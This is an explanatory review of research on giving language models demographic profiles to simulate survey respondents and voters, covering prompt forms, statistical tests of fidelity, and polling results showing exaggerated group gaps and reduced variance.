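# Giving language models the profiles of human groups: do simulated students, experts, voters and minorities behave like the real ones?

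## How a profile is given to a model, and what counts as a real difference

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Social scientists, pollsters and teachers have begun to use such models as stand-ins for people. They write a few lines telling the model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Republican from Texas or a sixth-grade pupil, ask it a question, and count the reply as that kind of person's answer. These instructions are the *profile*, and the character the model plays is a *persona*. One run of the model under one profile makes a *simulated respondent*, and a group of simulated respondents whose profiles match the make-up of a real population is a *silicon sample*. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced that last term in work on American voters. Low cost partly explains the interest in this method. One of the paper's three studies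 cost $29 in fees for GPT-3, the OpenAI model it used.

People who give profiles to language models mostly want to learn how groups differ. A pollster wants to know how far apart Republicans and Democrats stand, and a teacher wants to know which exercise a weak pupil will fail and a strong one will pass. Whether the simulated differences match the real ones depends partly on how the model is given the profile, and partly on how close the two must be to count as a match.

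### What a profile does to a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). The program draws one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come". After "Can you eat", "bananas" would be more likely than "home".

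A profile is text placed before the question, and it changes the probabilities of the words that follow. If the profile includes "I am a strong Republican", the model becomes more likely to complete "I voted for" with the name of a Republican candidate. The model's stored numbers stay the same whichever profile it is given.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) attribute a model's ability to portray groups such as Republicans or sixth-graders to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict how books, articles and forum threads continue. To predict a forum thread well, the model needs some representation of the people posting in it, including their goals and writing style. On this account, the model resembles an author with many characters, and a profile selects one of them.

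Most models in use have also gone through *instruction tuning*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its classic form. People write examples of good replies to requests, and the model trains on them. People then rank several of the model's own replies from best to worst, and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer.

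A tuned model therefore has a character before anyone gives it a profile. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant, and a profile has to displace it. The model also reflects some of the tastes of the people who did the ranking. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors for this work.

A silicon sample weights a model's answers by how common each background is in the population. If B is a person's background and V is a vote, the share of the population that votes a certain way is the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backgrounds. The researcher takes P(B), the mix of backgrounds, from a real survey, and the model supplies P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a background. The weighting corrects for one known problem, that people who write on the internet are a skewed sample of any country. It doesn't correct errors in P(V | B), and Argyle and colleagues' method depends on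 the model getting that part right.

### Forms of profile

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected the prompts used in 47 earlier papers. The most common forms are very short, such as the one-line label "You are a Hispanic woman" or, in the third person, "Think of a Hispanic woman". Some researchers copy the format of a data file ("a person of gender 'female'"), and others imply the group only through a name such as "Ms. Hernandez".

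A first-person backstory is longer. One by Argyle and colleagues begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." It goes on to give race, sex, income and age, all from one real survey respondent's record. The text stops where the model has to continue, for instance with four words that describe Democrats. If the respondent had skipped a question, the researchers left out the sentence based on it.

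In the interview format, the same facts come as questions with answers already filled in. An interviewer asks "What is your age in years?" and the reply is 29, or asks whether the person ever discusses politics with family and friends and the reply is yes. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 eleven such answers from a real respondent and asked it to supply the twelfth. This format helps because the earlier exchanges show the model that it should reply with one of the options offered.

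A role title names an occupation or a stage of life, as in "You are a sixth-grade student" or "You are an expert in international security". *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the template "I want you to act as a [demographic] decision maker", with versions for age (child, elderly person) and education (elementary school, college). The model has to fill in almost everything else about the person, including how much a sixth-grader knows.

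The last form consists of a person's own earlier answers, such as "Asked whether most people can be trusted, you answered no." If one real person supplies enough of them, the simulated respondent becomes a *digital twin* of that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 sub-studies of such twins, on subjects from politics to luxury consumption. The earlier answers can also come from the model itself. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) gave each simulated respondent up to three of its previous replies, so that later answers could depend on earlier ones. Most earlier studies asked the model each question separately, so only the profile linked two answers from the same simulated respondent.

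The form in which a profile is given can matter a great deal. Lutz and colleagues asked five openly available models, in English, to write self-descriptions under different profiles. When the profile was a third-person label for a Hispanic person, OLMo-2-32B wrote nearly 99% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English. When the same facts were given in interview format, it wrote all of them in English. The form made a smaller difference on survey questions. For OLMo-2-7B, the best of the five, the average distance from the real distribution of answers was 0.14 with a direct label and 0.12 with an interview, where zero is a perfect match and random answers score 0.25. A finding about "simulated Hispanic women" may therefore not hold for a different model or a different form of profile.

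### Five tests

Argyle and colleagues used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how closely a model's pattern of answers across groups matches the pattern among real people. They proposed four criteria: readers should be unable to tell the simulated text from human text; readers should be able to infer the profile from the answer; the answer should follow naturally from the profile; and the relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. They set no numerical threshold for any of these.

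A crude caricature could meet a good part of that list. If every simulated Republican denounces socialism, readers will guess the profile more easily than they would from real Republicans, some of whom give mild or mixed answers. Most of the weight therefore falls on the last criterion, and it splits into questions that one can measure:

1. Does the profile change the output at all?
2. Is the change in the right direction?
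3. Is the gap between groups the right size?
4. Is the spread within each group right?
5. Do answers to different questions hang together as they do in people?

Chance complicates the first test, because the model draws its tokens at random and two runs of an identical prompt give different results. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated answers with a European survey of 30 countries and 42 questions. For each question, it measured the correlation between simulated and real country averages, which differed between two identical runs by a median of 0.060. If a new profile moves the correlation by only 0.03, that is therefore not evidence of a real difference.

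With 100 simulated respondents under each of two profiles, and opinion near an even split, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages is about 7 points, so a 10-point gap could well be luck. With 10,000 under each profile, it falls to 0.7 points. Researchers can easily add simulated respondents, so they can detect almost any real influence of the profile, however slight. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond a slight influence, though failing it with a large sample is much more informative.

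Even when a profile has a consistent effect, a study may not compare it with the matching human group. The study of illusory pattern perception, the tendency to see a link in data where none exists, found more of it in models told to act as children than in models told to act as elderly people, on all three of its tasks. However, it compared every role with the same human baseline, rather than comparing simulated children with real children. The role changed the models' responses, but it remains unclear whether age changes people's responses in the same way.

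Testing direction requires real data for each group. With two groups, the one that supports a policy more in reality should also support it more in the simulation. With more groups, their order should match as well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked what a marketing or policy team would ask, which is which segment of the population holds an attitude most strongly. Across four models, the simulation identified the wrong segment in 50 to 72% of cases. This test is harsher than comparing two groups, since a small error is enough to swap two segments that lie close together, but it is the one that matters to anyone who intends to act on the result.

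### The right total from the wrong groups

An invented example illustrates the next two tests, which concern the gap between groups and the spread within them. Two groups of equal size say yes or no when asked if they support a policy. Among real people, 62% of the first group and 48% of the second support it. One simulation gives 90% and 20%, and another gives 55% for both.

| | Real people | First simulation | Second simulation |
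|---|---|---|---|
| Support, group 1 | 62% | 90% | 55% |
| Support, group 2 | 48% | 20% | 55% |
| Support, total | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Gap between groups | 14 points | 70 points | 0 points |
| Variance between groups | 0.0049 | 0.1225 | 0 |
| Variance within groups | 0.2426 | 0.1250 | 0.2475 |
| Share of variance between groups | about 2% | about 49% | 0% |

The total is 55% in every column, so a pollster who checks only the total will pass both simulations.

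The lower rows come from a standard decomposition of variance. With a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0, the variance of all the answers together is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 in each case, because the overall share of yes answers is always 55%. The part between groups is the average squared distance of the group averages from that overall share. It is 0.07² = 0.0049 for the real groups, which sit 7 points either side of 55%, and 0.35² = 0.1225 for the first simulation. The rest is disagreement among members of the same group. Dividing the between-group part by the total variance gives the share that group membership explains, which statisticians call eta-squared. That share is only about 2% in the real population, compared with about half in the first simulation.

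A correct total of this kind also depends on the sizes of the groups. Here the errors cancelled only because the two groups were the same size. If the first group made up 70% of the population instead of half, real support would be 57.8%, but the first simulation would give 69%.

*Exaggeration* is a simulated gap between groups that is wider than the real one, as in the first simulation, where a 14-point gap became 70 points. Those figures are invented but realistic. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 60 to 69% in the models' answers.

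*Flattening* here means that the members of a simulated group vary less than the members of the real group do. Chen and colleagues instead use "flatten" to mean the loss of differences between groups. This happens in the second simulation, where the gap between the groups disappears but the members of each group still disagree with one another about as much as real people do.

On a yes-or-no question, exaggeration tends to bring flattening with it, because a group's average fixes its spread. A group that is 62% in favour has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356, and at 90% this falls to 0.09. On a longer scale, one fault can occur without the other. For example, two real groups might average 3.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, with a variance of 1 inside each. If a simulation has four-fifths of each group answer 3, and the remaining fifth answer 4 in one group and 2 in the other, it reproduces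 both averages and the gap between them. But the variance inside each group drops to 0.16, and the share of variance between groups rises from about 4% to 20%.

A high eta-squared alone is not enough to tell which of the two faults produced it, so a careful study measures the gap separately. Chen and colleagues did this and found that simulated gaps were two to four times as wide as the real ones.

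There is also plenty of evidence that simulated answers vary less than human ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares silicon samples with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, on 27 questions. The samples retained about 24% of the human variance, and on eight of the questions every simulated respondent gave the same answer. One reason may be that models assign nearly all the probability to one answer. Lutz and colleagues read the probabilities directly for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and found that a single option had a probability above 0.999 in 88% of instances. In those instances, running the same profile a hundred times will produce the same answer almost every time. Any variation then has to come from differences between profiles, and there are few of those when the profiles list only race and sex.

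The two faults appear together in real polling material. Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, reads the existing studies as showing that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), which covers Pew's own test, reports exaggerated differences between demographic groups and some nearly universal answers.

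### Whether the answers fit together

A simulation could get every percentage right in every group and still produce combinations of answers that no real person gives. Suppose half of a population supports policy A and opposes policy B, while the other half does the reverse. A simulation that chooses each answer by a separate coin toss will also show about 50% support for each policy, but about a quarter of its respondents will support both policies and about a quarter will oppose both, which nobody in the real population does.

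Argyle and colleagues compared pairs of answers using Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two categorical variables are associated. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) scores silicon samples separately on how well they rank participants and how well they recover the correlation between two psychological scales, to see whether samples that do well on one also do well on the other.

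Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, had a small model imitate ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, either by putting a profile in the prompt or by training it further on text written by members of the group. They compared each group's average answers to 193 World Values Survey questions with the real ones. They also compared the correlations between questions, which show whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another. The extra training came closer to the real answers on individual questions and profiles came slightly closer on the correlations, but neither method matched the human pattern.

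Group averages don't show whether individual simulated respondents resemble real people. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group doesn't change the score of Williams and colleagues, even though it destroys every link between one person's answers. For their own measure, they treat each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a single point and find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated respondent. They then divide the 95th percentile of those distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A new sample of humans scores 1.00, and higher scores mean that some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

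Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an American election survey, where lower scores are better. A simple program that draws each answer independently from the real percentages, with no links between questions, scored 1.16 and 1.25. The program had the advantage of using the real percentages, so it is a benchmark rather than a fair competitor. It is still an undemanding benchmark, and none of the six models matched it under the main settings.

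The models failed in two ways. Some produced respondents who clustered around typical combinations of answers, which Kumagae and Kaneko connect with flattening. On the election survey, others produced combinations far from those of any real person, which Kumagae and Kaneko connect with *misportrayal*. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) summarises the misportrayal argument as saying that a model gives the answers outsiders believe a group would give.

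The form of the profile also made some difference here. When Kumagae and Kaneko gave each simulated respondent its full history of answers instead of at most three, the score improved in all twelve combinations of model and survey. It became significantly better than the score of the program without links in two combinations, but it never reached the score of a standard statistical model that also copies the correlations between pairs of questions.

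## American voters: GPT-3 and the election surveys of 2012 to 2020

This method began with a study of American politics. Argyle and colleagues, at Brigham Young University in Utah, posted the study online in September 2022 and published it in the journal *Political Analysis* in February 2023. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 and trained on text up to 2019. They argued that a model trained on so many people's writing contains many biases, some opposed to each other, and that a suitable profile can bring out those of a particular group. Most discussions of bias in such models had treated it as a single fault.

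The paper's three studies test GPT-3 against the four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. All three studies take their mix of backgrounds from real surveys, so the results depend on how well GPT-3 predicts a person's answers from their background.

### Four words about each party

In an earlier survey, Rothschild and colleagues asked Americans for four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. Argyle and colleagues wrote a backstory for each respondent and had GPT-3 supply its own lists of words. They then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, some written by people and some by GPT-3. The judges guessed the writer's party, rated how positive and how extreme each list was, and noted whether it mentioned character traits, policy issues or social groups. Only then did the researchers tell them that a computer had written some of the lists, and ask them to pick out the computer's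 lists from eight more.

The judges couldn't tell the human lists from GPT-3's. They thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also rated the contents similarly, finding 38.6% of the human lists and 39.9% of GPT-3's extreme, and seeing character traits in 72.6% and 66.8% respectively. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing among Republican, Democrat and independent.

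That last difference is some evidence against caricature, since exaggerated lists should have made the party easier to guess than the human lists did. But four words give a judge little information. The judges also thought a computer had written nearly 40% of the human lists, so this is a fairly easy test to pass.

### Predicting the vote

The second study used the 2012, 2016 and 2020 editions of the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey that accompanies each presidential election. Each profile stated up to ten facts about a real respondent: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. The last two were not yet available for 2020. The text ended with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probabilities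 that GPT-3 assigned to the next word. They counted "Trump", "Donald", "Republican" and "conservative" towards Trump.

GPT-3 gave the profile of a white, churchgoing 29-year-old from Louisiana who was a strong Republican a 96% probability of voting for Trump. The probability was 75% for a moderate 45-year-old Texan who leaned Republican and 10% for a 58-year-old Black New Yorker who was a strong Democrat.

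To compare these figures with real votes, the researchers counted every probability above 50% as a Republican vote and the rest as Democratic. They then calculated a tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each two-way choice depends on a cutoff along an underlying bell-shaped scale. It estimates how closely the scales behind the predicted and actual votes are related, with 1 meaning a perfect relationship and 0 meaning none.

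| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, real respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Correlation, all respondents | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Correlation, strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Correlation, independents leaning to a party | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Correlation, pure independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
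| Same vote, all respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Same vote, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The 2020 column is the most interesting because GPT-3's training text ended before that election, so the model can't have copied the results. Its correlation was the highest of the three years, but its total was the least accurate, at six points too Republican. A model can therefore be good at sorting voters into likely Republicans and likely Democrats while misjudging how the whole electorate has moved.

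A high rate of agreement on individual votes can also be misleading when nearly everyone in a group votes the same way. For the 2016 election, GPT-3 matched the reported vote of 95% of liberals, but nearly all liberals voted for Clinton, so a program that always answered "Clinton" would have done about as well. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.25 for this group.

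The method failed for pure independents, people who lean to neither party. In 2020 it predicted their votes little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues call this group the only exception, and point out that political scientists also find it hard to predict: its members are the most torn between the parties, the least interested in politics and the least likely to vote. That defence is reasonable, but pure independents are also the only voters whose stated party gives no clue to their vote. This suggests that the method succeeded with everyone else because it could infer their vote from their party.

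### How much was left to predict

The profiles normally included both party and ideology. Anyone who knows a voter is a strong Republican can guess the vote without a language model, so the question is how GPT-3 used the other eight facts.

In an ablation analysis, Argyle and colleagues removed facts from the 2016 profiles and measured how often the predicted vote still matched the real one. GPT-3 could use either party or ideology to predict the vote, and party worked better. Some facts, such as state and interest in politics, made the predictions slightly worse. Without party and ideology, the remaining eight facts predicted the vote better together than individually. Argyle and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was combining several facts. This is a fair conclusion, but it leaves open how much combining them improved the predictions.

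Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models (LLMs) Good Social Predictors?*, measured this with GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model. Given all ten facts, it predicted 90.82% of votes correctly. Without party and ideology, its accuracy fell to 61.60%. Always naming the more popular candidate would have scored 51.9%, so about three quarters of the model's improvement over that simple guess depended on party and ideology.

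They ran the same comparison with a random forest, a standard statistical program that learns from examples, trained on 80% of the survey. It scored 90.29% with all the facts and 69.22% without the two political ones. So the other facts contained information about the vote, and GPT-3.5 missed a good part of it. However, GPT-3.5 had no training examples from the survey, and a method that needs none is useful to researchers without survey data.

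Yang and colleagues then tried questions that no fact in the profile came close to answering. They gave six models of the time, including GPT-4, the age, gender, marital status, education, employment, income and type of neighbourhood of Americans in a Gallup poll, and asked them to predict nine attitudes and behaviours, such as internet access and approval of the country's leadership. The score was the chance of ranking a random person who said yes above a random person who said no. All six models scored exactly 50% on seven of the nine questions, the same as giving everyone the same answer. The random forest reached 95% on internet access.

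Simulated voters can closely match the national total even when their profiles combine traits unrealistically. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, built profiles for the 2020 election by drawing each fact separately from the survey's percentages. This removes every link between the facts, so a profile can describe an extremely conservative strong Democrat. Ten samples of these profiles gave Biden between 56.6% and 58.0% of the vote, against 58.9% among real respondents. Profiles copied from real people gave 55.6%, which was further off.

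When Sun and colleagues simulated the parties separately, 99.96% of the Democrats chose Biden and 99.22% of the Republicans chose Trump. The fit was again worst for independents.

Real votes depend heavily on party, so a model's heavy reliance on it is not necessarily a mistake. In *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), shuffling party identification among the respondents lowered an ordinary regression's accuracy by about 31 points, around four times the loss from shuffling age, the next most important variable. But a model can rely on party and still get the totals wrong. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes a German replication in which GPT-3.5 relied heavily on party identification and overestimated support for the Greens and the left-wing party Die Linke.

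There is some evidence that models can also predict voting without the party label. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that four models reconstructed the pattern of Czech voting from social and demographic profiles, with education and age making the largest difference. The method averages the predicted probabilities over thousands of profiles, so errors about individuals can cancel out as long as they don't all favour the same party. The paper attributes the result to the models having absorbed the thousands of articles that every Czech election produces on how different groups vote. If so, the method should work best where the groups' behaviour is already well documented, which is also where researchers least need a simulation.

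A stricter test would have the model predict something far removed from what the profile states. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose giving the model a respondent's answers to one set of questions and having it predict the same person's answers to an entirely different set.

### Associations among twelve answers

The third study by Argyle and colleagues covered more than vote choice. The researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a 2016 respondent's twelve answers in the interview format and had it supply the missing one, repeating this for each question. This required more than 50,000 prompts for 4,270 respondents. The researchers kept the 1,782 respondents who had complete answers from both the survey and GPT-3.

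For each pair of questions, the researchers calculated Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. They did this once with only real answers and once with GPT-3's answer to one question and the real answer to the other. The two values differed by 0.026 on average. Associations that were weak in the human data were also weak in the simulated data, and strong ones were also strong.

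The percentages behind these associations were much less accurate. In GPT-3's answers, 97% of respondents were white, compared with 80% in the surveys, and 52% of voters chose a third candidate, compared with 8%. Cramér's V is largely unaffected by such errors because it adjusts for how common each answer is. The design also made the task easier by including eleven real answers in every prompt, so GPT-3 never had to invent two answers that fitted each other, as it would if simulating a whole respondent.

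### The same voters in ChatGPT

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) checked these results most directly. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) the profiles of 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 ANES and ran each profile 30 times. The simulated respondents rated sixteen groups, such as the Republican Party, Muslims and liberals, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* describes the prompts.

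Each of GPT-3's overall average ratings fell within one standard deviation of the human average, though this is a lenient standard because people's ratings varied so widely. The order of the groups, from most liked to least liked, was also largely right.

The overall averages concealed two problems with ChatGPT's answers, which appeared when the researchers separated the respondents by party. First, simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme, with errors of 10 to 20 points on the thermometer. Second, the ratings within each group varied far less than the human ones.

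This matters for one of the uses that Argyle and colleagues recommend, which is planning a study before paying for human respondents. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other one has grown since 2012, when it averaged 47.4 points on the thermometer. The number of people the survey needs is roughly proportional to (s/d)², where d is the change to detect and s is the standard deviation:

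- In the ANES data, d is 7.8 and s is 31.4, so (s/d)² is about 16.2.
- In the ChatGPT data, d is 12.5 and s is 16.1, so (s/d)² is about 1.7.

Based on the real figures, a survey needs roughly 300 respondents for a 99% chance of detecting the change. A researcher who relied on the ChatGPT figures would recruit only 33.

Bisbee and colleagues also ran 22 regressions to see how each fact about a person related to the ratings with the other facts held constant. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. For about 15% of the coefficients, then, a social scientist would have reached the opposite of the right conclusion, e.g. that a characteristic goes with warmer feelings when it goes with colder ones. The simulated data matched the human data best on the effect of ideology, but overstated the effect of party.

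They too tested how much the political facts contributed. A profile with only political facts was about as accurate as the full profile. One with only demographic facts had much larger errors on the parties, liberals, conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims. For most racial and religious groups, adding the political facts made little difference.

The results also changed when the work was repeated. Bisbee and colleagues ran an identical prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers were close to the April ones, but OpenAI updated the model between the June and July runs. In July the coldest ratings were higher and the warmest were lower, so the simulated Americans were less hostile to one another. The researchers also tried other surveys and other countries, and the simulated answers were often less accurate.

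I don't think these results overturn the vote correlations. A voter's party nearly determines their choice between two candidates, and cutting the probabilities at 50% treats a voter at 75% the same as one at 96%. A 100-point rating shows those differences. The models also differed, since ChatGPT had been instruction-tuned, which may itself reduce variety, and the original GPT-3 had not. Polling tests on newer models have also found gaps between groups that are too wide.

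### Hundreds of versions of one sample

Any silicon sample depends on the choice of model, its settings and the form of the prompt, and most studies report results for only a few such choices. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins of the University of Bern tried many of them when simulating the same people.

The first data set covered 85 participants who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated them in 252 ways, combining nine models at different settings for randomness or reasoning effort with three levels of profile detail and three ways of presenting the questions (all at once, one scale at a time or one question at a time).

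The two scales had a correlation of 0.26 among the real participants. Across the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One version with GPT-3.5 came very close to the real figure, at 0.24, with the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words) at 1. At a temperature of 1.5 the correlation was −0.18, and at 0.5 it was 0.00. No simulation ranked the participants well. The best rank correlations with their real scores were 0.40 on one scale and 0.22 on the other.

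The human data came from only 85 people and were unstable. When Cummins split the participants in half at random, the correlation in one half differed from that in the other by a median of 0.24, only slightly less than the simulations' error of 0.26. One version of the simulation came closer than the human half in 89% of the splits, more often than any other version. It used no demographic information, even though the method is based on giving the model a profile.

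Cummins then repeated the third study of Argyle and colleagues with 500 of the ANES respondents and 66 combinations of model, settings, prompt form and profile detail. Some models refused to guess a person's race, gender or age, which left 53 usable combinations. For each one, Cummins correlated the full set of simulated Cramér's V values with the human set. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original GPT-3 sample was above the median, at 0.72.

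The version that scored 0.84 used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, with a narrative profile and all the available facts. The same model, temperature and full profile had given some of the poorer results on the two psychological scales. A fuller profile was not reliably better either. Five of the ten best versions left out party, ideology and the other openly political answers, so the associations in this study depended less on those facts than the vote predictions did.

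One remedy is to choose the version on one half of the human data and check it on the other half. Cummins tried this on both data sets. It worked fairly well with the 500 ANES respondents, where the chosen version scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. It failed with the 85 participants, because the chosen version matched the correlation in the first half almost exactly (0.169 against 0.165) but gave −0.02 in the second half, where the real value was 0.357.

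## Poll respondents in 2025 and 2026: gaps between groups that are too wide

ChatGPT's simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart than real ones in 2023, and pollsters have since tried newer models on current questions. On 30 September 2026, Pew Research Center published a test of whether AI-generated answers can match the results of a high-quality opinion poll. Its researchers built digital twins, asked them about recent events and long-running topics, and compared several AI models. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

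The twins' two main faults, exaggerated gaps between groups and nearly unanimous answers, can't both be severe on the same question. If 98% of all simulated respondents agree, two groups of equal size can differ by at most 4 points. The size of the simulated gap must therefore depend heavily on the question.

Simulated respondents also give nearly uniform answers in economic surveys. According to *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026), Dalloul and Pfeifer compared five models with three surveys of economic expectations. The models' average inflation forecast was within a percentage point of the human average. But 44 to 70% of the people gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one, while almost none of the simulated respondents did.

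### Trump's approval and a zoning rule

Verasight, an American polling company, has published the most detailed figures on simulated polls. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones fail. It has also published its prompts and the results that favour simulation.

For the company's first test, Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, wrote profiles of 1,500 American adults who had taken a Verasight poll in June 2025. Each profile gave the person's age, gender, race, education, income, state, region, ideology and party. GPT-4o-mini did best of the OpenAI models he tried. Its national figures on Donald Trump's approval were off by an average of 4 points per answer option, compared with 23 for the worst model.

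| | Real respondents | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Disapprove of Trump, all adults | 55% | 60% |
| Disapprove of Trump, Black adults | 70% | 85% |
| Disapprove of Trump, young adults | 68% | 76% |
| Limit local zoning rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep local zoning rules | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know about zoning | 29% | 0% |

Within racial and age groups, the average error was 8 points, twice the national error. Real Black adults were 15 points more likely to disapprove of Trump than adults as a whole, and simulated ones were 25 points more likely. Simulated young adults were also too far from the average, but only slightly. The simulation got the direction wrong for people aged 30 to 44. Of the real ones, 37% approved of Trump, below the national figure of 42%, while 47% of the simulated ones approved, above the simulated national figure of 39%.

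The zoning question was about a proposal too recent to be in GPT-4o-mini's training text. The model reversed the result, and not just because it left out the undecided. Even among real respondents who gave an opinion, only 39% wanted to limit zoning rules.

Part of the problem was the prompt, which instructed the model to give its estimate of the most likely answer for each person. If 29% of every kind of person is undecided, "don't know" is never the most likely answer, so a model that follows the instruction perfectly will never give it. The same instruction can widen gaps between groups, because a model that estimates that 70% of a group disapproves will answer "disapprove" for every member whose profile contains no evidence to the contrary.

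Verasight's second test added voting records, each person's view of Trump's tariffs, step-by-step reasoning and a newer model, GPT-5. Its predictions of the 2026 congressional vote improved, but its predictions of Trump's approval got worse.

### Questions that pollsters seldom ask

In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, put these questions to 2,000 adults and to GPT-5.2, which answered from profiles that now included each person's 2024 vote. Across 52 single-answer questions, the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 14.5 points.

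The average error was 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. GPT-5.2 did best on questions that divide the parties. It was off by 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, and by 3.8 on interest in visiting an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park. It was off by 30 points on whether people had received inadequate medical care, which is hard to predict from their party and age.

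Morris and Leff also found that simulated percentages rose by only 0.82 points for each point of real support, and concluded that the model avoids extreme percentages. That would be hard to reconcile with Pew's near-universal answers, and a slope below 1 doesn't establish it. The slope equals the correlation between the simulated and real percentages multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. If the correlation were 0.8, the slope would be 0.8 even if the simulated percentages were just as extreme as the real ones.

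The method suits elections better, because party predicts the vote well. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The simulated data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight), and polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4 points in each party's share, so the simulation did respectably. However, 14 races is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't involve groups of voters.

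Companies that sell simulated respondents report better results. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* reports an average error of 3.3 points for the company's own product, compared with 5 to 6 points for ordinary online panels.

### Party gaps that came out too narrow

Verasight then tried to build the strongest simulated poll it could. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe the result, which they named THESEUS:

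1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from US Census Bureau data, with each person's real age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. They added facts about the local area, such as its median income and its 2020 vote.
3. They used regressions fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews to assign each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a set of news habits.
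4. They gave GPT-5.4 the profile and asked for the probability of each possible answer to 16 questions.
5. They weighted the results to match the population, as pollsters do with real respondents.

THESEUS was off by 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 on the congressional vote, about as close as a second real poll of 1,000 people would have come. Its average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points, and the largest was 12.8, on whether people had heard of recent events in Venezuela. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7. The interviews behind the third step would cost around $65,000 to $70,000.

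The errors were larger within each party, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Here, though, the gap between the parties was too narrow, because simulated Democrats weren't far enough to the left and simulated Republicans weren't far enough to the right.

The third step probably explains some of this. THESEUS assigned party, ideology and past vote through separate regressions, so simulated Democrats could be conservative Trump voters more often than real Democrats are. Lukewarm answers from GPT-5.4 would be reasonable for such a profile.

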